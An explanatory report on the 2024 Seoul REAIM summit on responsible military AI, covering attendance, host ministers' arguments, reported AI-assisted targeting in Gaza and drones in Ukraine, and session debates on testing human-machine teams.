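# The 2024 Seoul Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)

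## How the summit was organised and who attended

South Korea hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea had started the series in The Hague in February 2023. Delegations from more than 90 governments attended, along with military officers, company representatives, academics, students and staff of international organisations. On the second day, 61 states endorsed a closing document, the Blueprint for Action. Endorsement expresses political support but creates no legal obligations.

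Asia Business Daily called REAIM a "1.5-track" forum in *"Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024). Track one is official negotiation between governments, and track two is unofficial talk among experts; REAIM brings both groups together. Government representatives had one meeting of their own in Seoul, the ministerial roundtable. Most of the rest of the programme was open to anyone with a professional interest who registered.

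### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Public debate about AI in war tends to focus on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces also use AI for many other purposes. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), by Steene and Jenks, two Pentagon advisers, one on weapons policy and the other on legal matters for the US Army, describes several of them. These include decision-support systems, which analyse data and advise commanders, for example by proposing targets, but leave the decision to a person. The paper also lists systems that merge surveillance and reconnaissance data, and office software for payroll, accounting, recruitment and promotion. The Korea Times, in *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024), added logistics and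 cybersecurity.

The Dutch organisers gave REAIM a narrower scope. The Dutch government's *Call for Proposals* (2022) for the first summit limited the subject to military operations, meaning the use of force and the steps and decisions that lead up to it. This scope includes weapons, intelligence, data analysis, and command and control, but excludes payroll software.

Decision-support software is the main reason for drawing the line there. It doesn't fire weapons, so a rule about autonomous weapons may not cover it, yet its output can determine whom a commander decides to attack. Before the Seoul summit, the Dutch government's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024) said that rapid analysis of complex data might help commanders run more precise operations with less collateral damage, but that biased training data and weak human oversight might lead them to poor judgments and unnecessary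 destruction.

### Why the two governments started a new forum

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described REAIM as a joint attempt by the Netherlands and South Korea to widen the conversation beyond autonomous weapons, the sole subject of the longest-running international talks in this field. Those talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty in force since 1983. Their reference point is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. RSIS, in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), dated the talks from 2016. Other counts start a few years earlier, with the informal meetings that preceded the formal ones.

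The Geneva talks are also slow. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can stop an agreement. A week of negotiation in November 2026 ended with an undertaking to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Ireland and four other countries had wanted to open negotiations on a rulebook but did not succeed. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and two EU diplomats named six other governments that had resisted binding rules. The six included South Korea and the United Kingdom, two of the five governments that hosted REAIM in 2024. The allegation is second-hand, but it fits with the two countries' support for a forum whose documents are not binding.

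In 2022 the Dutch government took care not to appear to be setting up a rival to the Geneva talks. In its call for proposals, it left concerns about lethal autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and asked broader questions about how extensive use of AI affects decisions on force, who is accountable for those decisions, and how people and machines should work together. REAIM also differs from the Geneva talks in form. Companies and researchers help to fill the programme, and a closing document does not need consensus because it is issued with the names of the states that choose to endorse it. One objector therefore cannot block the text, but a government that dislikes it can decline to endorse it.

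### Two documents from February 2023

The first summit was held at the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *About REAIM 2023*). Two Reuters reports from the Seoul summit, *Summit to set AI military 'blueprint'* and *South Korea summit drafts 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024), mistakenly place it in Amsterdam. The organisers had planned for 1,000 to 1,500 people, but the Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates. The government also announced a Global Commission of experts to work out how to define military AI and how governments might regulate it.

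The meeting produced the Call to Action, a non-binding statement of 25 points (REAIM, 2023). Its endorsers undertook to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. They warned that adopting AI too late could lose them military advantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause accidental harm. Most of the remaining points encourage research, training and the exchange of good practice, and in one, the endorsers invite states to write national strategies. The text does not contain the word "weapon". According to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published by Just Security, 57 states endorsed it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The text was general and required little of them, which probably helps explain why the United States and China could both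 agree to it.

The United States launched its own document on the same occasion, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is also non-binding, but it addresses only states and is more specific about what their armed forces should do. Its ten measures include legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence systems, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The first version also had a provision on keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop reported in *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The later text, on which Steene and Jenks commented in November 2023, omits that provision. Support grew that month from 32 states on the first day to 47 by the time Vergun (2023) wrote *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures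 for global militaries*. Reuters reported that 55 states had endorsed the declaration by August 2024.

When governments met in Seoul, two voluntary texts already existed, a broad one supported by China and a more detailed one led by the United States. A senior South Korean official told Reuters that the new blueprint would draw on principles already set out by NATO, the United States and others.

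### Preparation and hosts

South Korea's ministries of Foreign Affairs and National Defense organised the summit together, and Ambassador Lee Won Ik headed the preparatory team. In early June, about 100 days before the opening, Lee convened the other agencies involved, including the three armed services, the Agency for Defense Development (which does the country's weapons research) and the Personal Information Protection Commission. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) reported that these agencies wanted the summit to reinforce two other gatherings that week. Defence ministers from South Korea and the member states of the UN Command, the multinational military command that dates from the Korean War, met on 10 September, and the Seoul Defense Dialogue followed on 11 and 12 September. The timing gave defence ministers a second reason to attend, and the Dutch minister went to both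 the summit and the UN Command meeting.

Before the summit, regional consultations took place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago during the first half of 2024, and an online event covered Europe and North America. RSIS, which helped organise the Singapore workshop, thought the series was most valuable for giving smaller and poorer countries a chance to work out their own positions. Officials from 12 countries, including China, India and Pakistan, joined the three hosts in Singapore on 26 and 27 February, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024). China was therefore involved more than six months before the summit.

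On 1 August the preparatory team briefed diplomats from around 90 countries on the draft programme, logistics and intended results. *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, outlined the summit's main structure and named two venues in central Seoul, the Lotte Hotel and the Westin Josun. It listed only the Netherlands and Singapore as co-hosts. Kenya and the United Kingdom had joined them by the opening day, making five host governments including South Korea.

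*The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the heads of the co-hosts' delegations. Three were defence ministers: Ruben Brekelmans of the Netherlands, Ng Eng Hen of Singapore and Roselinda Soipan Tuya of Kenya. The United Kingdom sent a senior civil servant, Paul Lincoln, second permanent secretary at its defence ministry.

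### The two days

The summit opened at the Lotte Hotel on the morning of Monday 9 September. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul gave the opening remarks and Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun welcomed the guests. Brekelmans then spoke for the co-hosts and said he hoped the summit would take the discussion of norms to "the next level".

The programme centred on three plenary sessions, which were panel discussions open to all participants. Each plenary had a set of related breakout sessions, smaller meetings on a single question run by a government or an outside organisation. For instance, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and Microsoft ran one jointly, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) ran another.

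At the first plenary, "Understanding the implications of AI on international peace and security", the panel considered how AI might alter the course of conflicts and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The second, "Implementing responsible applications of AI in the military domain", dealt with turning general principles into practice. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense counted 13 breakout sessions after the first plenary and 21 with the second (*The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation*, 2024). That afternoon, speakers from industry and academia gave the first of two "REAIM Talks", on what policymakers need to understand about the technology. In the other Talk, technical experts explained how engineers might build policy requirements into systems.

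The third plenary, "Envisioning the future governance of AI in the military domain", covered rules and international cooperation. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives a total of 47 breakout sessions, which leaves 13 for this theme. *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024) gives the same total. Song's *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit* gives 46, but the organisers' own count is more reliable. On either count, the organisers classed far more sessions under practical implementation than under security or governance.

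Cho chaired the ministerial roundtable on Tuesday 10 September, and Kim gave the keynote speech. Government representatives took turns stating their countries' general approaches, priorities and concerns, and their views on the prospects for cooperation. The hosts then presented the Blueprint for Action at a closing session. Alongside these meetings, the organisers held an exhibition by South Korean companies in the hotel lobby and a tabletop exercise in which young participants worked through scenarios of military AI use.

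### How many came

Published attendance figures range from about 1,000 to more than 2,000 people and from 90 to 96 countries, mostly because they are counts of different things.

The best-supported figure for the number of governments attending is "more than 90". The Foreign Ministry used it at the opening for the official delegations that had registered, and afterwards for the states represented at the ministerial roundtable. The Defence Ministry's figure of "90" appears to be the same number, rounded. The organisers had excluded Russia.

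The figure of 96 instead counts the countries of all participants, so an engineer or a student could add a country that had sent no official delegation. CISS (2024), whose experts took part, wrote of participants from "96 countries and regions", and Song, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, also wrote of participants from 96 countries. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, in *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), gave 96 too, but reported that 61 countries signed the Blueprint and 30 countries at the summit did not, for a total of 91. That total is closer to "more than 90" governments than to 96, but it is weak evidence because the 30 may be rounded.

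The Foreign Ministry announced on the first morning that more than 2,000 people had registered. Later accounts reported this as the number of participants, but actual attendance may have been somewhat lower. The Defence Ministry reported about 1,000 government officials, which would be roughly half of those registered. That figure is less certain, because Asia Business Daily, citing the two ministries, described a group of similar size as "delegates and guests". The newspaper also reported that 34 countries, including South Korea, had sent high-level diplomatic or defence officials, so well over half of the governments at the summit had sent lower-ranking representatives.

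The Seoul summit was therefore about as large as the one in The Hague, which drew some 2,000 people from more than 80 countries. It is harder to establish how much the number of governments grew, because the Hague figure covers participants of every kind and the Seoul figure covers official delegations.

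## What the host ministers argued, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza

South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, opened and closed the summit, and his speeches give the fullest account of why the hosts wanted rules for military AI. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, put more emphasis on what AI can do for an army. Armed forces were already using AI in Ukraine and Gaza. Its use in Ukraine supported the ministers' view that the technology has military value, but reports from Gaza cast doubt on Cho's claim that it can reduce harm to civilians.

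### Why Cho wanted rules early

Cho worried about the speed of change. In *Welcome Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), a toast at the first evening's reception, he recalled that a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and that almost two decades passed before another beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol. Generative AI came only one decade later. Cho thought the next ten years would probably bring military uses that nobody could yet imagine, with effects that might be "devastating if unchecked". But he also called the challenge familiar, because people have turned almost every invention to military purposes.

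That morning, in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), Cho had set the summit three tasks: assessment, application and anchoring governance. Assessment meant reaching a balanced understanding of how AI affects international peace and security, so that governments could agree on minimum limits. His examples were that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, undermine international peace and security, or threaten human civilisation. Hardly any government would openly defend doing any of these things, and only the first limit comes close to being something an outsider could check.

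He was more specific about application, or turning principles into procedures. He wanted participants to discuss legal reviews, safeguards against misuse, and ways to prevent autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight". In a legal review, a government checks whether its forces could lawfully use a new weapon before they adopt it. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires the states that have joined it to do this, but it is less clear whether they must review software that only advises a commander. The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation, since governments disagree about how much a person must know and do before an attack.

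Anchoring governance meant agreeing on a framework to maintain the limits and procedures. Cho argued that the framework had to be "agile" because the technology changes quickly, and that states could not build the framework alone. Private companies develop much of the technology, so rules written without them could easily be unworkable or out of date.

The most persuasive part of his case was historical. Cho cited the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1949, 75 years before the summit, as an example of what states can achieve together. He regretted that they had come only after two world wars, and urged governments to agree on norms for AI "before our time is up". If military AI could do harm on a comparable scale, a government that waited for proof would get it only when the catastrophe happened. Voluntary rules adopted early might do more good than a treaty adopted too late, and the slow pace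 of the UN weapons talks strengthens that argument.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Geneva Conventions bind the states that join them, while the document Cho presented in Seoul created no legal duties. The 1949 texts also built on conventions dating back to 1864, so the world wars were partly a failure to obey existing law as well as a result of having too little of it. And by September 2024 armies were already using AI to help choose targets, so it was too late to write the rules first, though governments could still hope to agree on them before the practice became routine everywhere.

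In his closing speech, Cho moved from civilisational threats to more ordinary military failures: unintended escalation, failures caused by algorithmic or systemic bias, and "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent". Escalation is a risk because opposing automated systems may react to each other faster than officers can consult. A biased system may misjudge some groups of people more often than others, for instance because its training data represented them badly. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues its assigned goal in a way its operators did not want.

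He weighed these risks against greater precision, less harm to civilians and more efficient peacekeeping, but gave no examples of these benefits. He concluded that "our will and choices", rather than the technology, would determine the future. This was a reasonable position for a host that wanted to regulate military AI without discouraging its use. But it left open what governments should do when an armed force says that AI has made its attacks more precise and others report the opposite.

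### Kim's double-edged sword and the Ukrainian drone

Kim was newly appointed as defence minister, according to Benzinga's Korean edition. He left office after President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law in December 2024. On 19 June 2026, in one of the resulting cases, a Seoul court sentenced him to three years in prison for revealing classified military information to a civilian, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role*.

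In his welcoming remarks, Kim called military AI a "double-edged sword", arguing that it dramatically improves what armed forces can do but can cause harm if they misuse it. He therefore wanted "thorough standards and norms", The Korea Times reported, and promised that his ministry would work with other countries to uphold ethical standards. Kim also gave the keynote at the ministerial roundtable the next day, but South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not summarise his argument in its account of the results.

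Many of the failures on Cho's list don't fit the split between good use and misuse that the metaphor suggests, because an army could use a system as intended and in good faith and still hit the wrong people. According to the ministry's summary of the welcoming remarks, Kim also warned of "unintended consequences," which comes closer to this problem.

Kim cited Ukraine as an example of AI's military benefits. In Reuters' translation, he said that "an AI-applied Ukrainian drone functioned as David's slingshot", comparing Ukraine to the biblical shepherd who killed a much stronger opponent with a simple weapon. Reuters explained that Ukraine hoped AI would help its drones overcome signal jamming and operate in larger groups.

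Jamming works because most small attack drones depend on a radio link that carries video to a pilot and steering commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, which drowns out the pilot's signal as the drone nears the jammer, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Onboard software can then take over. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the drone's computer tracks that vehicle in the camera image and steers towards it. The computer needs no outside instructions, so there is no longer a command signal to jam.

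The same feature reduces human control. A pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. A person still made the main decision if the pilot chose the target. But if the software also searches for targets and picks one, the drone is an autonomous weapon, and that change may require little more than new software. Two weeks before the summit, Stop Killer Robots (2024), a coalition of more than 250 civil-society organisations, told the UN weapons talks that manufacturers were already claiming such abilities for drones in use in Ukraine. Kim's example of AI's military value was therefore close to the case for which Cho wanted mechanisms of human oversight.

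Ukraine took part in the summit. The organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion, and had also left it out in 2023, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an Agence France-Presse report. The exclusion was consistent with Cho's remark about recent "acts of aggression" against the rules-based order. He named no country, but most listeners would have taken him to mean Russia. One of the two armies in the largest drone war was therefore absent from a discussion of how to use such weapons responsibly.

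### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

At the first plenary session, General Lee Young-soo, the chief of staff of South Korea's air force, said that AI had already transformed the battlefield in Ukraine and in the conflict between Israel and Hamas, and that the change would accelerate. The best-known systems in Gaza helped Israeli intelligence officers decide which people and buildings to attack, but did not guide weapons.

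The most detailed allegations came from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender as a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers knew that the system made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. If that rate held across the list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, although the army did not necessarily attack all of them. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the army often bombed him there.

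On 10 September 2024, the day the summit closed, Human Rights Watch (2024) published an analysis of Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and two other tools. One was the Gospel, which suggests buildings to attack. The other tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza.

The organisation's account of Lavender relies on a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Its method is called positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give an algorithm data about people the military already suspects and about a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds features that the suspects share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Officers then choose the score above which a person can become a target, and a lower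 threshold produces a longer list.

The weakness of this method is that a person can resemble a group's members without belonging to the group. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander suggests that such a system might raise someone's score for often changing phones or for being in a chat group with a suspect. Many civilians in a war do both. Under international humanitarian law, an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a high score does not by itself remove the doubt.

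Human Rights Watch believed that the presentation described Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. It confirmed that the military used something with the same function as "Where's Daddy?", but could not document when and where officers had used any of the four tools, or how far they had combined them with other intelligence.

Israel's military rejected the allegations in an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a longer defence in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. Under the procedure the IDF describes there, neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine each suggestion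 independently, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander then decides on the strike after assessing the likely harm to civilians. The IDF argues that it has to process vast amounts of intelligence because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides among civilians, and that the tools make mistakes less likely.

The April denial is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. The longer statement is compatible with much of what Abraham's sources said, because it describes the rules and they were describing their practice. Rules can require an independent examination even if officers under pressure to produce targets spend only 20 seconds on it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. By the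 middle of the year, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had concluded that the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than with accuracy.

Later reporting has confirmed that AI helped find people to attack. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli and US officials told The New York Times in April 2025 that Unit 8200 had used AI to locate and kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025) reported in *AP exposes Big Tech AI systems' direct role in warfare* that the Israeli military's use of AI and computing services from US companies had risen sharply. The IDF still maintained that its tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage.

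It is harder to say how many of the deaths in Gaza resulted from the software. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that destruction on this scale would have been impossible without it. He cites the army's own count of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. The daily rate was therefore at least about three times as high. He also recounts a newspaper report that, two days into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly told him to bring down buildings.

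The figures are good evidence that the army began attacking targets much faster, but they don't separate the effect of AI from that of political pressure or looser rules. If soldiers' testimony is right, the rules had loosened. The NZ Herald carried an estimate by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, that the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for one low-ranking Hamas member. In 2014, according to a former IDF legal adviser, the accepted figure had been one civilian for a high-ranking member. People set those numbers, as they set Lavender's threshold, so Cho's point about human choices applies here. But a more accurate system would not have protected the families of the men it correctly identified.

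Legal scholars have become more critical since the summit, though their conclusions still depend largely on the testimony of anonymous officers. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin argued that, if the reports are correct, it is unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths are foreseeable. She also cited reports that the Israeli military had widened its definition of a Hamas operative to include police and civil defence workers. In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law.

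### How much attention Gaza received in Seoul

Specialists had linked the two wars before the summit. In August 2024, *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (Rosen, 2024) cited Ukraine's AI-enabled drones and Israel's AI-assisted targeting as signs that AI-enabled warfare had arrived. Stop Killer Robots went further in its article *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), asking states to say whether the reported use of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza was acceptable and what their criteria for "responsible" use were. If governments could not answer, the coalition wrote, there seemed to be "little utility in these discussions". It also mentioned American use of similar systems in Iraq and Syria.

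The host ministers did not answer in public. Cho's speeches and the Blueprint for Action name neither war, but Kim's best-known example came from Ukraine. Naming Ukraine carried little diplomatic risk because Russia was absent. The ministers may have avoided mentioning Gaza because it would have been awkward for Israel's allies at the summit, especially the United States, but no published account confirms this.

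Gaza came up in less public settings. Brianna Rosen, who spoke at the summit, wrote in the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) that Chinese representatives at one breakout session had privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI there. She repeated this on Just Security's podcast *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), whose host called Gaza and Ukraine "battle labs" for the technology. This is only one person's account, and China had a political interest in criticising an American ally, but it shows that participants could discuss the subject.

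The programme gives only a rough idea of what else people discussed. HCSS (2024), the Hague research centre that serves as secretariat to REAIM's Global Commission, listed 27 of the 47 breakout sessions because commission members took part in them. None of the 27 titles mentions Gaza or Ukraine. One session, organised by Utrecht University, included a panel on AI systems already deployed in war and the lessons from their use. The university's advance notice, *Contesting Governance RAW project at the REAIM Summit 2024* (2024), said the panel would look at the risks to civilians. The speakers may well have talked about Gaza at length, but HCSS's short summary names no conflict.

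There are too few detailed accounts of the sessions to show that participants avoided the subject. The clearest complaint of avoidance concerns a different forum. In November 2024 the State of Palestine (2024) told the parties to the UN weapons convention that a number of states were "more comfortable speaking in theoretical terms" about AI in war than discussing its use against Palestinians.

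## What soldiers, companies and researchers argued in the sessions

Five people spoke at the first plenary session. General Lee Young-soo led South Korea's air force, Frederick Choo was deputy secretary of Singapore's defence ministry, and Mike Baylor was chief digital and AI officer at Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. The other two were researchers, Saeed Aldhaheri, who directs the University of Dubai's Center for Future Studies, and Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

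The Korea Times reported stage remarks by only two speakers, Lee, who discussed Ukraine and Gaza, and Baylor. Baylor argued that manufacturers, policymakers and users had to build guardrails together, and warned that regulation was struggling to keep up with the technology. His warning also supports a role for firms like his own, because the makers of a fast-changing product usually know before others what it will be able to do next.

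Scharre and Aldhaheri gave their views to Voon, a reporter for the Malaysian news agency Bernama. Scharre said the laws of war must apply to AI, but that no specific rules yet governed its military use. He wanted governments to decide which uses were acceptable and thought they could. He cited efforts to ban landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons, though he conceded such efforts do not always succeed.

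Blinding lasers are his best example. States banned them in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, China and Russia have all accepted the ban. None of the three has joined the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Outsiders would also find a ban on targeting software much harder to check than the ban on blinding lasers, because targeting software can run on the same computers as logistics software, while a blinding laser is a recognisable object with one purpose.

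Aldhaheri worried about an AI arms race and wanted governments to look for ways AI could strengthen peace. Neither report quotes Choo.

Speakers at the later plenaries paid more attention to engineers and to poorer countries. At the second, Yi Zeng and Jeroen van den Hoven spoke as members of REAIM's Global Commission. According to HCSS, which did not attribute the points individually, the commissioners advised that engineers should learn ethics early in their training, design systems around ethical values from the start, and validate them.

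Rachel Adams, head of an AI policy research organisation, spoke at the third plenary about unequal access. In *Bridging the AI Divide*, her summary of the talk for the Global Center on AI Governance, she argues that donated computing power would do little to close the gap, since even many European countries lag far behind the United States and China. Poorer countries could adapt existing AI models instead of building their own, but many of those models are biased when used outside the West, and correcting them takes scarce skills. Adams also warned that sharing AI and data in conflict-prone regions could make conflicts worse, so she wanted legal safeguards along with wider access. These two aims conflict. At another session, researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) discussed how export controls could promote responsible use, but such controls restrict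 the kind of transfer that poorer countries want.

### Testing the operator together with the software

Five specialists from the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore described their breakout session in unusual detail in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024). The paper argues that armed forces should test an AI system and its operator together, as a human-machine team. Engineers usually measure how often an algorithm gives the right answer, but nearly every military AI system works with a person, who may correct its mistakes or overrule it when it is right.

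David Helmer, of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, said many designs rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but developers generally do not check whether people do so. They also often ignore cases in which the person rejects a correct answer.

The report gives an example but does not work it out. A system whose algorithm is 95 percent reliable may perform worse in practice than one at 90 percent, if its operators struggle to make up for its failures. A simple formula, which is not in the report, shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *f* the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overturns, and *c* the share of its errors that the operator catches and corrects. Then:

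team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term covers correct outputs that the operator leaves alone, and the second covers errors that the operator corrects. Suppose operators of the 95 percent system overturn 3 percent of its correct outputs and catch only 10 percent of its errors, perhaps because it fails so rarely that they have stopped checking. The team is right 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 92.65 percent of the time. If operators of the 90 percent system overturn 1 percent of its correct outputs and catch 70 percent of its errors, their team is right 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 96.1 percent of the time. The team with the more accurate algorithm makes almost twice as many mistakes. These values of *f* and *c* are illustrative, not measurements.

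In the first case the operator makes the system less accurate, since the algorithm alone would have scored 95 percent. An operator adds accuracy only when *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 9 for the 90 percent algorithm and 19 for the 95 percent one, so an operator has to be more discerning to improve on a better algorithm. Requiring a human check doesn't guarantee that the operator will meet the threshold. The 20-second checks in Gaza that an Israeli officer described, for instance, would probably catch few errors.

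The formula weights all mistakes equally, although attacking a civilian is far worse than missing an enemy vehicle. It also covers only accuracy, but commanders remain legally responsible for an attack, which is another reason to involve a person.

Measuring *f* and *c* is difficult because a study of a human-machine team may have only tens of participants, while developers normally test an algorithm on a very large number of cases. If 30 operators each judge 40 outputs from the 95 percent system, they make 1,200 judgements but meet only about 60 errors. If they catch six of these, the best estimate of *c* is 10 percent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 20 percent, or outside that range if operators differ greatly. Testers could plant extra errors, but operators who often see the system fail will probably be more alert than soldiers who rarely do.

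Helmer added that tests with people usually come late in development, when changes are hard to make. Simulated operators would allow many more tests, but nobody has yet validated a good enough simulation. He did not think AI had created a wholly new problem, since soldiers already surprise designers by how they use, or refuse to use, ordinary equipment.

Michael Boardman, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argued that if the user has to answer for the result, testers must also examine the user's training, understanding of the system and ability to intervene. He said testers must repeat this work whenever conditions change, sometimes quickly and in the war zone. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives an example of why retesting is needed: a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles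 in a desert.

Kate Conroy, of Queensland University of Technology, discussed how to assess operators. Researchers already track eye movements and ask people about fatigue and mental overload, but they will have to adapt these methods to systems that developers keep updating after deployment. She also wanted new standards for general-purpose AI, covering qualities such as truthfulness and ease of use.

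Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army argued that military rules tend to prescribe what goes into a system's development, which may not work for something as unpredictable as AI. He preferred to judge systems by their results. Doing so requires measurements that Helmer said nobody could yet make reliably. Hepworth also proposed that armed forces share data on how their AI performs, to build confidence between them. Allies might agree to that, but rivals have a reason to hide their systems' weaknesses.

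Manoj Harjani of RSIS, the Singapore school, expected politics to interfere. He argued that governments might judge a testing standard by who helped write it, and that an armed force might keep whichever practice its strongest faction backed. He considered complete agreement between countries unrealistic and suggested working from the most widely accepted standards.

The organisers also asked the audience what human-centred testing should include. Only about a fifth of those present worked mainly in testing; the rest came from fields such as law, diplomacy and defence policy. The report gives their answers as majorities without counts:

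| Audience response | What human-centred testing might include |
|---|---|
| More than half agreed, with little dissent | Testing with operators in realistic conditions before use; evaluating how effective systems are with operators; compliance with international humanitarian law |
| More agreed than disagreed | Updating systems after human feedback; assessing effects on people; letting human factors influence purchases; designing systems to support human decisions and human agency |
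| Evenly split | Designing for operators' wellbeing; asking stakeholders about their values; reducing human bias |
| More disagreed than agreed | Measuring human performance; giving priority to reducing unintended harm; improving justice |

The audience supported testing with operators but rejected measuring human performance. These positions are hard to reconcile, because evaluating a team requires recording what the person does. Some participants may have thought that measuring performance meant grading soldiers. The options were loosely worded, and without counts the result is weak evidence either way.

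Another session dealt with explainability, or how far people can understand why a system produced an output. It would cover legal, ethical, technical and operational perspectives, according to the Asser Institute's *Breakout Session at REAIM 2024* (2024). Explanations might help an operator catch more errors, though a plausible explanation of a wrong answer could make errors harder to catch.

### How far to move on from autonomous weapons

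The audience at the testing session also listed subjects it did not want to spend time on, including autonomous weapons, definitions, ethical principles and mathematics. Brianna Rosen, who chaired one panel and spoke on another, wrote for the Carnegie Council that people at the summit increasingly agreed that debate had focused too much on autonomous weapons and battlefield tactics, and too little on decision-support systems and AI's effects on relations between major powers. SIPRI (2024) reported a full room for a panel it hosted with the Swiss government on what people working on military decision-making could learn from the debate about autonomous weapons.

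The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took part in the summit and wanted to keep autonomous weapons on the agenda. In a speech at the time, an ICRC representative said that states must develop new legal limits on these weapons, and warned that without them the weapons might make life-and-death decisions without human intervention.

The two positions are compatible in principle, since governments can regulate both weapons and advisory software. But diplomats have limited time, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons were the most likely route to a binding rule. Governments that opposed binding rules therefore stood to gain if discussion shifted from weapons to advisory software, even if the researchers who recommended the shift had good reasons.

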